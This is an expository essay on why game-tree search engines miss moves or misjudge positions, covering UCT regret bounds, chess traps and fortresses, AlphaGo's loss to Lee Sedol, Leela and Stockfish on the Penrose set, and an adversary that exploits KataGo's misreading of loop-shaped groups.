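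*Super-Exponential Regret for UCT, AlphaGo and Variants* (Orseau and Munos, 2024) corrects an oversight in the 2007 proofs and extends them to the search rule of AlphaGo and AlphaZero. It assumes a prior of one half for each of the two actions and a constant exploration weight. It shows that if a position on the right path must receive m visits, the position before it must receive at least (m / (cL))², where L is the length of the path and c already includes the prior. This is the squaring rule from the chain of neglected moves, with a gap of 1/L.

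For L = 20 and c = 2, the paper's general formula gives at least 2²⁵⁶ visits, or about 10⁷⁷, before the search first finds the reward of 1. (The paper gives 2²⁰⁴⁸, but it appears to use a natural logarithm where the formula has a base-2 logarithm.) A full binary tree of depth 20 has about a million final positions, so a program could check all of them quickly.

Orseau and Munos note that the bound fails for a search that never visits a finished line twice, since such a search would soon use up the exits. To keep the bound, they assume instead that the tree never ends, which is a fair approximation for a search that stops far short of the end of a game. *Understanding Sampling Style Adversarial Search Methods* (2012) correctly objects that such worst-case results can't explain why UCT does well in Go with a limited number of visits. Most positions are nothing like this tree, but those that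 the evaluator underrates until the last move of a long defence do resemble it.

Coquelin and Munos also proposed multiplying the exploration term by a factor that grows exponentially with the depth remaining below a position. This removes the worst case, but the search must then sample both actions almost evenly for a time exponential in the depth, so it loses the selectivity that makes Monte Carlo search useful.

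### Shallow traps in chess

A Monte Carlo search can also miss short refutations. In *On Adversarial Search Spaces and Sampling-Based Planning*, Ramanujan, Sabharwal and Selman (2010) studied moves that let the opponent force a win within a few plies. They call such a move a level-k search trap if the forced win takes k plies, so a minimax search of k + 1 plies always detects it.

Traps are common in chess. In 200 grandmaster games, the three researchers found a trap of level 5 or lower in about 12 percent of the positions reached after 47 plies. In games that mixed random moves with an engine's choices, the figure was as high as 15 percent. They expected far fewer in Go, where the result depends on territory across the whole board and a game seldom ends abruptly.

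They then let UCT examine as many positions as minimax needed to find the trap. UCT should have scored the trap move near −1. With a level-1 trap, it at least separated the moves clearly, scoring its preferred move at −0.083 and the trap at −0.250. With a level-5 trap the scores were −0.056 and −0.066, and with a level-7 trap they were +0.011 and +0.004, too close for a reliable choice.

One possible explanation was that UCT had seldom visited the trap move. To test this, Ramanujan and colleagues started the search from the position after the trap move, so that every visit went there, and allowed ten times the effort minimax needed. The value for the level-3 trap quickly fell to −1. For traps at levels 5 and 7 it stayed above −0.15, although some runs found the level-7 win after about five times minimax's effort. UCT was searching too deep in the tree. Nearly 70 percent of its visits in the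 level-5 trap and nearly 95 percent in the level-7 trap went beyond the depth of the forced win.

These experiments show that forcing the search through one critical move is not enough if the search neglects another a few plies later. They do not measure how often AlphaZero or Leela would miss the same traps, because they used neither priors nor a learned evaluator, and a good policy network gives many winning replies a high prior.

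The survey *Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2021) describes hybrids that run a shallow minimax search at various stages of a Monte Carlo search. These hybrids need no evaluator because the minimax search checks only for wins and losses decided by the rules, so they can't help with a fortress or a long capturing race whose outcome is more than a few plies away.

### Pruning and reduced depth in alpha-beta engines

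Chess engines add shortcuts to alpha-beta that can change its result. *Chess AI* divides these into forward pruning, which skips some moves entirely, and reductions, which search some moves less deeply. In forward pruning, for example, an engine may stop examining a position whose score is far below what the player can already secure elsewhere. The standard example of a reduction is late move reductions, which search moves later in the list less deeply because they assume the engine has sorted the better moves to the front.

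Both shortcuts depend on scores that a blind spot can distort. A sacrifice that wins only after a long sequence of moves looks like a loss of material, so the engine tends to rank it low and search it shallowly. In one blocked chess position, an engine finds the breakthrough only when it has to score every move exactly.

These omissions are temporary in principle. Stockfish stops applying each pruning technique above a certain depth, and reductions stop mattering as the nominal depth grows without limit. Reductions also add up more slowly than neglect does under PUCT. If an engine reduces the search depth by three plies at each of three moves in a line, it needs about nine extra plies of nominal depth to see the end of the line.

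*Chess AI* measured such a delay on Plaskett's puzzle, an endgame study by Gijs van Breukelen. In a corrected version, White has a forced mate 30 plies deep that depends on a bishop sacrifice at White's third move. Stockfish 14 found it only at a nominal depth of 37, after 24 minutes, probably because other third moves leave White with more material, so the sacrifice came late in Stockfish's move list. On the original version, Stockfish reached depth 30 in 77 seconds and depth 39 in about 18 minutes, which is 14 times as long for nine more plies.

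Leela failed to find the mate after searching 60 million positions. Of these, 92.5 percent came after a knight capture with a prior of 15.8 percent, and 7.4 percent came after the winning first move, whose prior was 7.4 percent. That was about 4.4 million positions, so the winning move was hardly neglected, but Leela's predicted line after it omitted the bishop sacrifice. When the experimenters played the first move for Leela, it found the mate after 5.5 million positions, which suggests that the original search had stopped not far short. Stockfish needed around 500 million from the same point, so Leela's selective search was far more efficient once it started in the right place.

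Some failures on chess puzzles have causes other than neglected moves. Zahavy and colleagues, citing Steingrimsson's work on Leela, report that the engine often missed a solution because it had not explored the move enough, but in other cases it found the right move without evaluating the position correctly.

### AlphaGo's fourth game against Lee Sedol

In March 2016 AlphaGo, DeepMind's predecessor to AlphaZero, beat the Go champion Lee Sedol 4–1, losing the fourth game after an unexpected 78th move by Lee. Google later wrote that, according to its data, the move had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being played. AlphaGo's policy network had learned from human games, so this figure probably reflects the prior. With c = 1 and a gap of 0.5, the search would first try such a move after 25 million visits.

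A low prior can explain why AlphaGo did not prepare for Lee's move, but not why it replied badly. Demis Hassabis, who led the team, identified the reply, move 79, as the mistake. Lee's stone was already on the board by then, so its prior no longer mattered. WGBH's *After three losses master go player scores a win against computer* (2016) quotes Hassabis as saying that the value network's output was still around 70 percent at move 79 and dropped sharply only at move 87. The search must have missed something further down the tree or misjudged the positions it reached there.

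Aja Huang of DeepMind discussed the failure in a June 2016 talk. According to notes in wineandgolover's forum thread *AlphaGo "Bug" Is Fixed*, his slide offered two possible explanations. The answer may have been too deep in the tree, or the value network may have been weak because its training set had too few similar positions. The two problems may well have compounded each other, since a value network that misjudges each position along the way also keeps the search from going deeper.

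Move 37 of the second game, which AlphaGo itself played, had the same reported probability. If the gap is only 0.05, the search first tries a move with a prior of 1 in 10,000 after 250,000 visits instead of 25 million, and then visits it many more times if its value is favourable. By the time of Huang's talk, AlphaGo answered Lee's move 78 correctly. A contributor who had watched the recording attributed the improvement mostly to further training.

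## Chess fortresses and scores that stay flat as depth grows

In a chess fortress, a search can examine all the right moves and still return the wrong score, because the tree contains no refutation to find. The defender keeps making harmless moves that the attacker can't stop, until the drawing rules end the game.

Chess has no agreed formal definition of a fortress. In *Formal definition of fortresses*, Steingrimsson asked programmers whether one existed and quoted the usual informal features, which are that the stronger side has no useful pawn breakthrough, its pawns are firmly blocked, its king can't get in, and the defender always has a spare move. The defender needs the spare move because chess players may not pass, and without one the defender may have to weaken their own position. H. G. Muller replied with a working definition for endgame tables, under which a position is a fortress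 if the defender can draw without checking the enemy king forever and without winning material by force.

### A wall across the board

A game between Arshak Petrosian and László Hazai at a 1970 junior tournament ended in a fortress that even a non-player can follow. *Computer Challenge 01* (Müller, 2023) gives the moves. White has a queen against a bishop, and each side has seven pawns. Pawns move straight ahead but capture diagonally, so two opposing pawns that meet head-on block each other. This has happened on six of the board's eight columns, and on a seventh, one empty square separates the two pawns. The last column has no pawns, but Black's bishop blocks it, protected by two pawns.

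White's king and queen can't get past this wall. The queen can attack the bishop and several black pawns, but Black protects all of them, so any capture gives up the queen for a bishop or a pawn. Black only has to move the king around on the far side. The players continued this way for six moves and agreed to a draw.

This is the fortress in which Guid and Bratko found that Rybka's score hardly changed between 2 and 20 plies. It always lay between 6.74 and 6.80 in White's favour, a little more than the difference in material. (By the usual rule of thumb, a queen is worth nine pawns and a bishop three.)

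Greater depth doesn't change this score because twenty plies of sensible play only rearrange the pieces and leave the fortress intact. White still has a queen against a bishop at the end of every such line. Black can't force the game into a position that the evaluator judges correctly, so there is no evidence against the score until the search reaches a draw by rule.

### How far away the draw by rule is

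The move that completed the wall was a pawn move, so the 50-move count starts at zero with White to play. If neither side moves a pawn or captures anything, the draw comes after 100 plies. But White has one harmless pawn move left, on the column with the empty square, and can save it until the 99th ply. That restarts the count and postpones the draw to ply 199. In general, if the attacker moves first and can spare k pawn moves or captures, where k is at least 1, the draw comes after

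100k + 99 plies

At any smaller depth, the search still backs up the inflated score. The official rules allow an even longer delay, because if neither player claims the draw, the game ends automatically only after 75 moves by each side (*New Approaches to Strategic Thinking in Dynamic Games*, 2026). White's spare pawn move would then postpone the end to ply 299.

Spare moves also keep the score wrong as the game continues. When the draw is only a few plies away, the search finds it, but also finds the pawn move that restarts the fifty-move count. The score therefore stays high, and the program plays that move just before the limit. Monroe and Chalmers describe a tournament game in which Stockfish's score stayed above +3 for more than 100 moves, so captures or pawn moves must have restarted the count at least once.

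The repetition rule seldom ends a fortress game sooner, because the attacker can avoid repeating positions. In the Petrosian–Hazai fortress, the white king and queen share 17 safe squares, which allows 17 × 16 = 272 arrangements. White needs only about 50 to reach the 50-move limit without a repetition, even if Black's king steps back and forth. *New Approaches to Strategic Thinking in Dynamic Games* proves more generally that a player who can force a win can do so without repeating a position, so a repetition rule never changes whether a position is won, drawn or lost. It can only end a drawn game earlier, if the attacker allows a repetition.

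Checkers has the same problem. fierz (2021), in *Fortress detection?*, describes a position in which White moves a single king in and out of a corner while Red, a piece ahead and with many more kings, can never win. Red has so many king moves that the engine's repetition check never takes effect. Another contributor counted about 4.5 billion sequences of 11 plies from that position and estimated about 4 × 10¹⁷ of 20 plies. An engine that recognises positions it has already searched would avoid much of this work, but the evaluator would still score the remaining positions as winning for Red.

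### Guid and Bratko's test for a fortress

Guid and Bratko proposed using a flat score as a sign of a fortress. In a won position, they argued, scores should rise as the search deepens, because the search reaches positions closer to the win. If the score stops changing beyond a certain depth, the attacker is probably making no progress. Several moves should also receive the same or nearly the same score, since they all lead to the same aimless play.

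Guid and Bratko tried this on twelve positions that the grandmaster Mark Dvoretsky had classed as fortresses in an endgame manual. Rybka and Houdini, two of the leading engines of the time, searched each position to depths from 2 to 20 plies. In all twelve positions, both engines' scores barely changed beyond some depth. Houdini's scores fluctuated slightly, but much less than Guid and Bratko would expect in a won or lost position. Both engines had hand-written evaluators, so the results don't automatically apply to learned ones.

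They also show the scores of individual moves in an elementary fortress, where White can't cross a barrier near one corner of the board. Rybka's five best moves had practically the same score from 9 plies on, and exactly the same at 20 plies.

The experiment supports the claim that fortresses produce flat scores in engines of this type. It can't show how often a flat score means a fortress, because the twelve positions included no won positions for comparison. Guid and Bratko support the claim that scores normally rise in won positions with one example and a citation of Guid's doctoral thesis. They acknowledge that the method still needs to be tested on a statistically significant set of cases.

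They recommended it mainly for correspondence chess, where players have days to choose a move and may consult engines. If a high score stops rising as the engine searches deeper, the player has reason to look for another plan.

### Won positions with flat scores

Guid and Bratko's own paper includes the ending of king and rook against king, which is a win for the side with the rook. The 2006 version of Rybka kept returning a score of 4.92 unless its search reached checkmate, so the flat-score test would classify this elementary win as a fortress.

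The 100 games in which Rybka failed to win 19 times at ten plies began from positions where mate takes 16 moves, with a tablebase supplying the best defence. Rybka's wins took 32 moves on average, twice the minimum, and it still failed in several games at 12 plies. The two-ply search, which won every game, also needed considerably fewer moves. (The comparison may favour the two-ply search somewhat, because its games began from randomly chosen positions, and 16 moves is the longest win this ending allows.)

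So a score can stay flat because no progress is possible, or because the evaluator doesn't measure the progress that is possible. The scores at successive depths look the same in both cases. Later versions of Rybka no longer had this evaluation fault.

In another position from Dvoretsky's manual, White seems unable to break through but can win by sacrificing two of its three remaining pawns. White advances a pawn to a square where either of two black pawns can capture it. Whichever one does, White then forces a breakthrough by advancing another pawn. The scores of Rybka's preferred moves hardly changed with depth, so the simple test would classify this position as a fortress too.

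With its normal settings, Rybka didn't choose the pawn sacrifice even at 30 plies. When Guid and Bratko made it calculate an exact score for every legal move, the sacrifice became its first choice at 17 plies. Exact scoring takes much longer than a normal search, but it made Rybka search the sacrifice thoroughly enough to find its benefits.

The exact scores also gave an earlier clue, because the score of the sacrifice kept rising between 2 and 10 plies, although it was still lower than the scores of other moves. Guid and Bratko therefore added a second step to their method. If the best move's score is flat, the program should score all legal moves exactly to a moderate depth and look more closely at any whose score is rising. Scoring all the moves to 12 plies in the breakthrough position took less than ten seconds on a 1.83 GHz computer.

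That second step works only if a winning plan starts to produce gains within the depth of the check. In the Petrosian–Hazai game, White could have won by declining Black's offered queen, but the win is very slow. In Müller's main line, White walks the king across the board and manoeuvres until Black runs out of useful waiting moves. The first capture, a knight sacrifice, comes on the 45th ply.

Müller's article includes engine tests of this position by Michael Taktikos. Almost all the engines showed a winning score but took the queen, which leads straight into the fortress. A neural engine did best, followed by Crystal 5 and a modified version of Stockfish, which both have code for detecting fortresses. These two declined the queen but gave nearly all the moves they listed about the same winning score, and they followed the winning plan only after long manoeuvres and some repetitions. Guid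 and Bratko list equal scores for many moves as one sign of a fortress, but here they occurred in a won position.

Expert opinion is not a reliable standard for fortresses either. Dvoretsky's manual gave a winning plan for this position, and Guid and Bratko repeated it. When Müller proofread the fifth edition in 2019, the proof did not convince him. Neither he nor his engines could prove a win or a draw, so he left the example out. The first correct published solution appeared in 2021.

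Tablebases have also refuted some supposed fortresses. In a 1959 game, Whitaker gave up a rook for a knight to reach an ending against Ferriz's queen and announced a draw, but the tablebase shows a forced win for Ferriz in 19 moves. Dvoretsky may still have been right about all twelve positions in the experiment, but a stricter test would include wins and draws confirmed by tablebases.

### Rules based on lack of progress

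The grandmaster Miguel Illescas, who worked on IBM's chess machine Deep Blue, had a similar idea. In a message that Friedel published in 2017, Illescas recalled suggesting to his colleague Murray Campbell that a program could treat exactly equal and stable scores for several best moves as a sign that there was no win. He believed nobody had tried it, either because fortresses were too rare to interest programmers or because programmers were lazy.

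Tsvetkov, in *Endgame fortress handling*, proposed a more precise rule. The program should declare a draw if less than a quarter of the non-pawn material, by value, remains, one side leads by more than three pawns, and the score has risen by no more than half a pawn in the last ten moves. The half-pawn margin allows for small changes as pieces move to better or worse squares. Tsvetkov expected the rule to lower the program's rating by at most half an Elo point and could think of no exception in late endgames. However, Rybka's rook ending would have been an exception, because White has a single rook, the score is 4.92, and ten moves of play need not change it.

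Tsvetkov also admitted that one of the fortresses posted to support the rule might be faulty, because the queen seemed to have a way in. Another contributor recalled an experimental change to Stockfish that gradually reduced the score after 30 moves without a capture or pawn move. Tsvetkov said the change failed in testing, and he thought this was because it also applied to middlegames, where a pawn breakthrough may stay available for a long time.

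In 2021 Muller suggested to Fierz a similar reduction, based on the number of moves since the last irreversible one. Fierz objected that Red still had three or four irreversible moves available in the position from which the checkers fortress arose. Even if the reduction began after only ten plies, Red could use these moves to keep restarting the count, and the search would have to reach about 50 plies before the score fell. Fierz also objected that many real wins in checkers require long series of reversible king moves, so the reduction would lower their scores too.

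### Recognising the fortress in the evaluator

Muller had objected to Tsvetkov's rule on different grounds. Many of the positions in that thread have features that an evaluator can check without searching, such as a trapped king, more than six interlocked pawns, or an attacker with almost all its strength in one piece. A program could use these features to trigger a closer examination, which would add almost no computation in the many positions that lack them. In Muller's view, no search trick can replace this knowledge, however much computation it uses.

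Ferdy, a contributor to the same thread, had tested 45 engines on eight simple fortresses, with one second per position. An engine received full points for a score within half a pawn of zero and fewer for scores further away. The best engine, Fire 4, earned 67 percent of the points, a 2014 version of Stockfish 37 percent and Rybka 2.3.2a 10 percent. Since every engine had the same time, much of this spread probably comes from how many of the eight patterns each engine's programmers had built into its evaluator.

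Tabibi, Felner and Netanyahu (2004) developed a general method for detecting fortresses in endings with only kings and pawns. It checks whether the pawns form a barrier that the attacking king can't cross, and then whether the barrier is permanent. This adds practically no computing time. The method doesn't cover the Petrosian–Hazai position because a queen and a bishop are still on the board.

The programmer Robert Hyatt, posting as bob in *endgame challenge*, saw only two options, searching 50 moves deep or recognising the fortress in the evaluator. He warned that a program whose evaluator can't recognise fortresses may steer a won game into one, or lose a drawn game that a fortress would have saved. Another contributor suggested a compromise. If a 15-move search shows no progress, the program could place the attacker's pieces on other squares to see whether any arrangement wins, then check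 whether the attacker can force that arrangement.

### Detecting fortresses during the search

Joe Ellis, the programmer of Crystal, combined the two approaches. *Funny fortress position*, a thread begun by zamar (2010), concerns an ending with a queen and four pawns against a rook, a bishop and three pawns. Stockfish had scored it at +4 for the side with the queen. In 2020 a contributor posted the scores of Black Diamond, a version of Stockfish that includes Ellis's code. These scores are from the defender's point of view.

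| Search depth in plies | Score | Time in seconds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −3.17 | under 0.01 |
| 5 | −3.79 | 0.01 |
| 9 | −3.15 | 0.01 |
| 10 | −1.52 | 0.03 |
| 14 | −0.80 | 0.10 |
| 15 | 0.00 | 0.20 |
| 26 | 0.00 | 17.90 |

The score reached zero at 15 plies, much too early for the 50-move rule to be the cause. Ellis explained that the code searches further when play starts to go in circles and also changes the evaluator's score. Depth alone therefore can't explain the correction.

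Louis Zulli objected that this kind of detection comes too late if the fortress first appears at the end of a long line from the middlegame. With no search left, the program uses the evaluator's ordinary score of about +5 and may never steer towards the draw. Ellis replied that the extra search also applies at the horizon. On the program's top-rated line, the extra search continues until the circular play is resolved, but elsewhere Ellis had to restrict it to shallow depths to save time. Guid and Bratko's method would face the same difficulty, because checking just 1,000 positions at the horizon would take almost three hours at ten seconds each.

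Uri Blass suggested having Stockfish play the position out against itself at a fixed depth and moving the score towards zero if the game was drawn. Another contributor, Ovyron, pointed out that the engine might miss the only winning breakthrough in every game and so draw them all. Blass answered that the result would only be used as an evaluation within a larger search, which could still reach the breakthrough if it went deep enough. Guid and Bratko had found that 30 plies were not deep enough for Rybka, with its normal settings, in Dvoretsky's pawn-sacrifice position.

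## Neural chess engines on fortresses

Guid and Bratko measured engines with handwritten evaluators. A network trained on millions of games might have learned to recognize fortresses, and in 2021 the grandmaster Hedinn Steingrimsson tested whether several Leela networks had. He collected fortresses and altered them by adding or removing pieces, which makes it harder for a network to succeed by relying on a position's resemblance to a familiar one. In one of these positions, White can't stop a black pawn from becoming a queen and has to find an arrangement of pieces and pawns that will keep the white king safe behind them.

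Zahavy and colleagues, summarising Steingrimsson's study, report that even the best network failed on some of the fortresses after a million visits. Results improved when Steingrimsson considered several of Leela's top moves instead of only the first, or guided the engine through successive stages of a position. More exploration also helped. These remedies are better suited to cases where Leela neglected the right move than to cases where it found the move but still misjudged the position.

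### The Penrose set

Zahavy and colleagues built the Penrose set to test whether a program evaluates positions correctly. It has 53 positions: the Penrose position from 2017, a second one by Penrose, 27 positions related to these two, 18 other blocked positions, and six taken from Guid and Bratko's and Steingrimsson's work. The correct value is 0 for a loss, 0.5 for a draw and 1 for a win, and an answer counts as correct if the program's value after the search is within a tolerance of it (0.25 and 0.1 are both mentioned in the paper). A second collection, the Challenge set, has 15 puzzles that require the right moves, many of which build a fortress.

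Three engines analyzed both sets with 16 processor threads, first at 2 minutes per move and then at 20. Stockfish 8 has a hand-written evaluator, Stockfish 15 has a neural one, and Crystal 4.1 is the Stockfish derivative with Ellis's fortress-detection code. The table gives the percentage of positions solved.

| Engine | Penrose set, 2 min | Penrose set, 20 min | Challenge set, 2 min | Challenge set, 20 min |
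|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stockfish 8 | 30.4 | 32.2 | 34.7 | 46.7 |
| Stockfish 15 | 42.3 | 56.6 | 46.7 | 51.3 |
| Crystal 4.1 | 54.5 | 58.5 | 51.8 | 53.3 |

Stockfish 15 did better on the Penrose set in 2 minutes than Stockfish 8 did in 20, so something in the newer engine helps with fortresses. It may not be the network, because the search also changed between versions. Increasing the time from 2 to 20 minutes gave Stockfish 8 about one more correct value out of 53, and Stockfish 15 seven or eight more. Crystal's score after 2 minutes was already most of the way from Stockfish 15's 2-minute score to its 20-minute score.

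According to the solutions listed in the paper, 46 of the 53 positions are draws, so a program that called every position a draw would have scored 87 percent, well above any engine's score.

Zahavy and colleagues' comments on individual positions suggest where extra search time helps. The comments are based on a web version of Stockfish, well below its full strength. It correctly scored the Penrose position as a draw when Black had only one bishop, but not with two or three. They suspect that engines evaluate positions incorrectly above some threshold of material. The number of free pieces may matter as much, since each extra bishop multiplies the lines that the search has to examine. Stockfish also did better on variants in which the trapped side is close to stalemate, where the search can reach a draw under the rules.

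AlphaZero solved 40.9 percent of the Penrose set with a million visits and 45.3 percent with 100 million. The two figures are hard to compare because the million-visit runs appear to have used networks with shorter, weaker training. Even so, with a hundred times the visits and probably a better network, AlphaZero solved only two or three more positions. Elsewhere the paper reports that AlphaZero solved only 3.64 percent with a million visits. A stricter tolerance may explain much of the gap.

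### One player or a team

*Diversifying AI* mainly examines whether a group of different players solves more puzzles than one player. Zahavy and colleagues trained a single network with an extra input that specifies which of ten players to imitate. During training, nine players received a reward for placing their pieces differently from the others, while player 0 trained only to win. Each player runs its own search on a puzzle.

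With 100 million visits per search, plain AlphaZero gave the right value in 24 of the 53 Penrose positions. Player 0 averaged between 26 and 27, and at least one of the ten players was right in 29. Reaching 29 would require already knowing each solution in order to pick a player who found it. A usable program has to choose from the search results alone, and the rule Zahavy and colleagues used did no better than player 0 (49.7 percent against 50.3).

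The selection rule may be part of the reason. It narrows the choice to players whose searches return nearly the highest value for the side to move, then picks the most cautious of them. In practice, this is close to picking the player with the highest value. When the attacker is to move in a fortress, that player's evaluation has the largest error.

Diversity helped more with finding moves than with evaluating positions. On the Challenge set, AlphaZero solved 30 percent, player 0 and the selected player each solved 42 percent, and the team with perfect selection solved 53 percent. One would expect this result if the players neglect different moves but share much of the error in their values. The evidence is thin because the 100-million-visit comparison rests on one training run of each system, and five percentage points on the Penrose set amount to fewer than three positions.

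### What the search did to AlphaZero's values

For a few positions, Zahavy and colleagues report the network's value before search and the value after it. In one Penrose variant, White has only two legal moves, and both draw. The network scored both as wins for White, and search corrected the value to a draw.

Search did not correct the network's evaluation of the original Penrose position, which is a draw. The network gave all legal moves the same prior and predicted a win for White. After the search, the value predicted a loss for White.

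Another version of AlphaZero started half of its training games from the puzzle positions, without being given the solutions. Before any search, it correctly scored the Penrose position as a draw after the right king moves and a loss after any other move. A network of ordinary design can therefore represent the answer to this position, which ChessBase had presented as a possible key to human consciousness.

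This version solved 96 percent of the Penrose set, so it also got some of the wins and losses right. The results were less convincing on positions left out of training. With a random split, the network solved 15 of 17 unseen positions, about as many as a program that always answers "draw" would solve. When the experimenters withheld the whole family of the 2017 Penrose position, the network solved 2 of its 17 members, although 15 of them are draws, so little of what it had learned about the walls in training carried over to a new one.

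### Transformer networks

AlphaZero's network is convolutional, so each layer combines information from neighbouring squares. A single transformer layer can combine information from every square. That might help with a fortress, where the outcome can depend on whether a wall has a gap at the far end of the board.

Monroe and Chalmers, working within the Leela project, illustrate their transformer CF-240M with three positions. In the one labelled "fortress detection", the network finds the only drawing move, a king move, and evaluates the position as drawn. This shows that the network can recognise a fortress, but a single chosen example doesn't show how often it does so.

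The second example, a trapped rook, is better designed. The network plays to trap the rook when a white pawn stands on a certain square, but not when the pawn is missing. The fortress example lacks a similar comparison, such as the same position with one gap in the wall, so the network's answer could come from a general tendency to score blocked positions as draws. The transformer evidence is therefore weaker than the evidence from Steingrimsson's test or the Penrose set, both of which include altered positions.

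### A queen sacrifice in April 2025

*Man and machine* (McShane, 2025) describes a fortress that arose in a game between Stockfish and Leela in April 2025. After its 47th move, Stockfish evaluated the position as practically a certain win. Leela then gave up its queen for a knight. Stockfish was left with a queen and two rooks against a rook, a bishop and a knight, but these pieces had no square through which to enter Leela's position. The game ended in a draw after 132 moves.

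Members of a computer chess forum ran other engines on the position, in a thread that opens with the game, Uski's *Nice queen sacrifice from Lc0*. The table gives their scores for the queen sacrifice, converted to White's point of view. (Lc0 is the program that runs Leela's networks.)

| Engine | Search | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Stockfish 17.1 | depth 35, about 5 minutes | +3.12 |
| Stockfish 17.1, after analysing later positions | depth 60, 8.9 billion positions | +1.99 |
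| Crystal 5 KWK | depth 33, 5.4 billion positions | +0.88 |
| Crystal, 2024 development version | depth 37, 113 billion positions | +0.11 |
| Lc0 0.31.2 | 10 minutes | about +1 |

Search added almost nothing to the move or score that Lc0's evaluator produced. Lc0 chose the sacrifice within the first few positions it searched, with a score of about one pawn in White's favour. An earlier version scored the sacrifice at +0.85 and the next-best move at +8.27, so the network clearly distinguished the fortress from a lost position. But the score then stayed about one pawn from a draw for the full ten minutes.

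Stockfish 17.1 also preferred the sacrifice at depth 35, because it scored every other move above +5. Its score for the fortress was still badly wrong. *PAWN* (Tang, Davulcu and colleagues, 2026) notes that Stockfish has calibrated its scores to the probabilities of winning, drawing and losing since version 15.1, so +3.12 means an almost certain win, not just extra material.

Peter Martan, who ran both tests, obtained the lower score of +1.99 by first letting Stockfish analyse the position that arose after 80 moves, where it returned +1.03 at depth 52. He then stepped back through the game, and Stockfish's stored results from the later positions lowered the score of the earlier one. Martan already knew how the game went, so he had in effect supplied the deep line.

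Deeper search made the error worse in the position before the queen sacrifice. Eelco de Groot ran Promenade, a Stockfish derivative, on White's decision at move 47. It recommended the move that Stockfish played, and its score rose from +2.60 at depth 23 to +4.24 at depth 43, after 775 million positions. The lines it printed as best play didn't include the queen sacrifice that leads to the fortress. By Guid and Bratko's test, a rising score is a sign of real progress, but here it rose because the search had not yet found that reply.

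Crystal found the sacrifice within seconds, but in a fresh run its evaluation took almost 27 minutes on 30 threads to reach +0.11. As a rough control, de Groot moved White's king to a square from which it could recapture the queen. Crystal then still evaluated White as about 2.5 pawns ahead after searching 6.5 billion positions, so its code doesn't treat every blocked position as a draw.

These are single runs on different computers, some with results left over from earlier analysis, and nobody has proved that the position is a draw. The runs also predate Stockfish 18, which came out in 2026. Other reports from this period are even less exact. The essay *Generalisation isn't actually that important*, for example, gives no depths, visit counts or version numbers. It shows a blocked position in which White has extra rooks but can't use them. Stockfish scores the position as a clear win until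 the 50-move draw comes into view, and according to the essay, Leela does no better.

### Scores that shrink with the 50-move count

In a fortress, an engine's score often starts to fall long before the search reaches the draw. One cause is the correction by which Stockfish shrinks the evaluator's score as the 50-move count rises, since its network doesn't receive the count as an input. With 200 as a round value for the constant, the corrected score is

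E · (1 − n / 200)

where E is the evaluator's score and n is the 50-move count, in plies, at the position being scored. That position lies at the end of a line, so n is the count on the board plus the plies searched since.

Suppose the evaluator scores a fortress at +6, the search looks 30 plies ahead, and White has no pawn move or capture to spare. The score stays near +6 until the search reaches the draw under the fifty-move rule, about 30 plies before it occurs, and then falls toward 0.

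| Count on the board, in plies | Count at the horizon | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | +5.1 |
| 40 | 70 | +3.9 |
| 69 | 99 | +3.0 |
| 70 | 100 | 0 |

About half of the false advantage disappears gradually, and the other half disappears all at once when the search reaches the draw. The engine doesn't recognise the fortress in either case. The correction also shrinks the score of a slow but real win, such as White's in the Petrosian–Hazai game, by the same factor. It has the least effect when the engine is considering a trade into a fortress, which is when a warning would be most useful, because the trade resets the fifty-move count.

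If White has a spare pawn move, the search can place it near the end of the line, and the score returns to almost +6. The correction can also lead the program to sacrifice a pawn to reset the fifty-move count, because the sacrifice scores about +5 when quiet play scores +3.9.

Something similar may have happened in the April 2025 game. For 69 plies after the queen sacrifice, neither side captured anything or moved a pawn. By then, any search of 31 plies or more would have shown that quiet moves led to a draw. Stockfish then gave up both its rooks for a rook and a pawn, which McShane calls the only try. This did not break the fortress, and the game had gone 91 plies without a capture or pawn move when the organisers declared it drawn.

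AlphaZero's network receives the number of plies since the last capture or pawn move as an input, so it can learn how this count relates to a draw under the fifty-move rule. Zahavy and colleagues used this in training by adding copies of the puzzle positions with the count already at 20, 40, 60 or 80 plies. Starting at 80 puts the draw only 20 plies away, which makes it easier to learn. With this addition, on top of other changes that increased exploration, the share of the Penrose set that AlphaZero solved rose from 96 to 100 percent.

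### Which side pays for the error

A defending engine can hold a draw even when its score is badly wrong, as Komodo did in the Penrose position. Friedel recalls an earlier example from 1979, when David Levy had a queen against the program CHESS 4.8, which had a pawn one step from promotion. The program scored its position as completely lost, yet it defended perfectly and drew, because it only needed to rank its moves correctly.

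In a fortress, the attacker gains nothing from ranking its quiet moves correctly, because they all keep an advantage that cannot be turned into a win. The attacker's important mistake is entering the fortress in the first place, as White did by taking the queen in the Petrosian–Hazai game. It is less certain that Stockfish gave away a win at move 47 against Leela, because nobody in the forum thread showed that another move would have won.

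An attacker who trusts the wrong score can also lose. The Penrose set includes a position that arises from the Penrose position after careless play by Black. White can force mate in five moves there, but the web version of Stockfish still scored Black as winning.

Misjudging a fortress can also hurt the defender when it has a choice of moves. Stockfish 17.1 scored Leela's drawing sacrifice at +3.12 for the attacker and would have played it only because every other move scored above +5. If a losing move had scored +2.5, Stockfish would have rejected the draw, as engines did with the bishop sacrifice in Friedel's study.

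Such errors had little effect on Stockfish's overall results. It won the match against Leela that included the April 2025 game, and it won the season 27 superfinal of the Top Chess Engine Championship by 35 wins to 18, with 47 draws. *Season 27 superfinal games 91-100, season summary* (2025) mentions two games that ended in a rook-against-queen fortress, and in one of them Stockfish's score showed a win for a while. According to the same report, very large differences between the two engines' scores have been quite rare in recent superfinals.

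A comment on *Generalisation isn't actually that important* explains that developers test every change to Stockfish in a long series of games between the old and new versions. Fortress detection has never improved the engine's results enough to justify the added code. The commenter expected that fixing the fault would be easy but would make the engine slightly weaker overall.

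## Why Go networks misjudge loop-shaped groups

The best-known blind spot of Go networks makes them lose games, whereas a chess engine that misjudges a fortress usually draws instead of winning. The networks misjudge cyclic groups, in which connected stones of one colour form a large loop. Enemy stones sit inside the loop, and more enemy stones can surround it from outside and capture the whole group.

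Wang and colleagues trained an adversary, a program designed only to beat KataGo, and it learned to lure KataGo into building such loops. In one game they describe, KataGo searched with 1,600 visits per move and estimated its winning chances at above 90 percent before move 10. At move 20, the adversary began a small square group that looked dead by normal standards. KataGo's stones formed a loop around it, and from move 74 the adversary spent more than 100 moves surrounding the loop from outside. Until move 189, KataGo could have saved the loop with a simple move that even a player with a few months' experience might find. After that the loop was lost, although play continued for another 109 moves.

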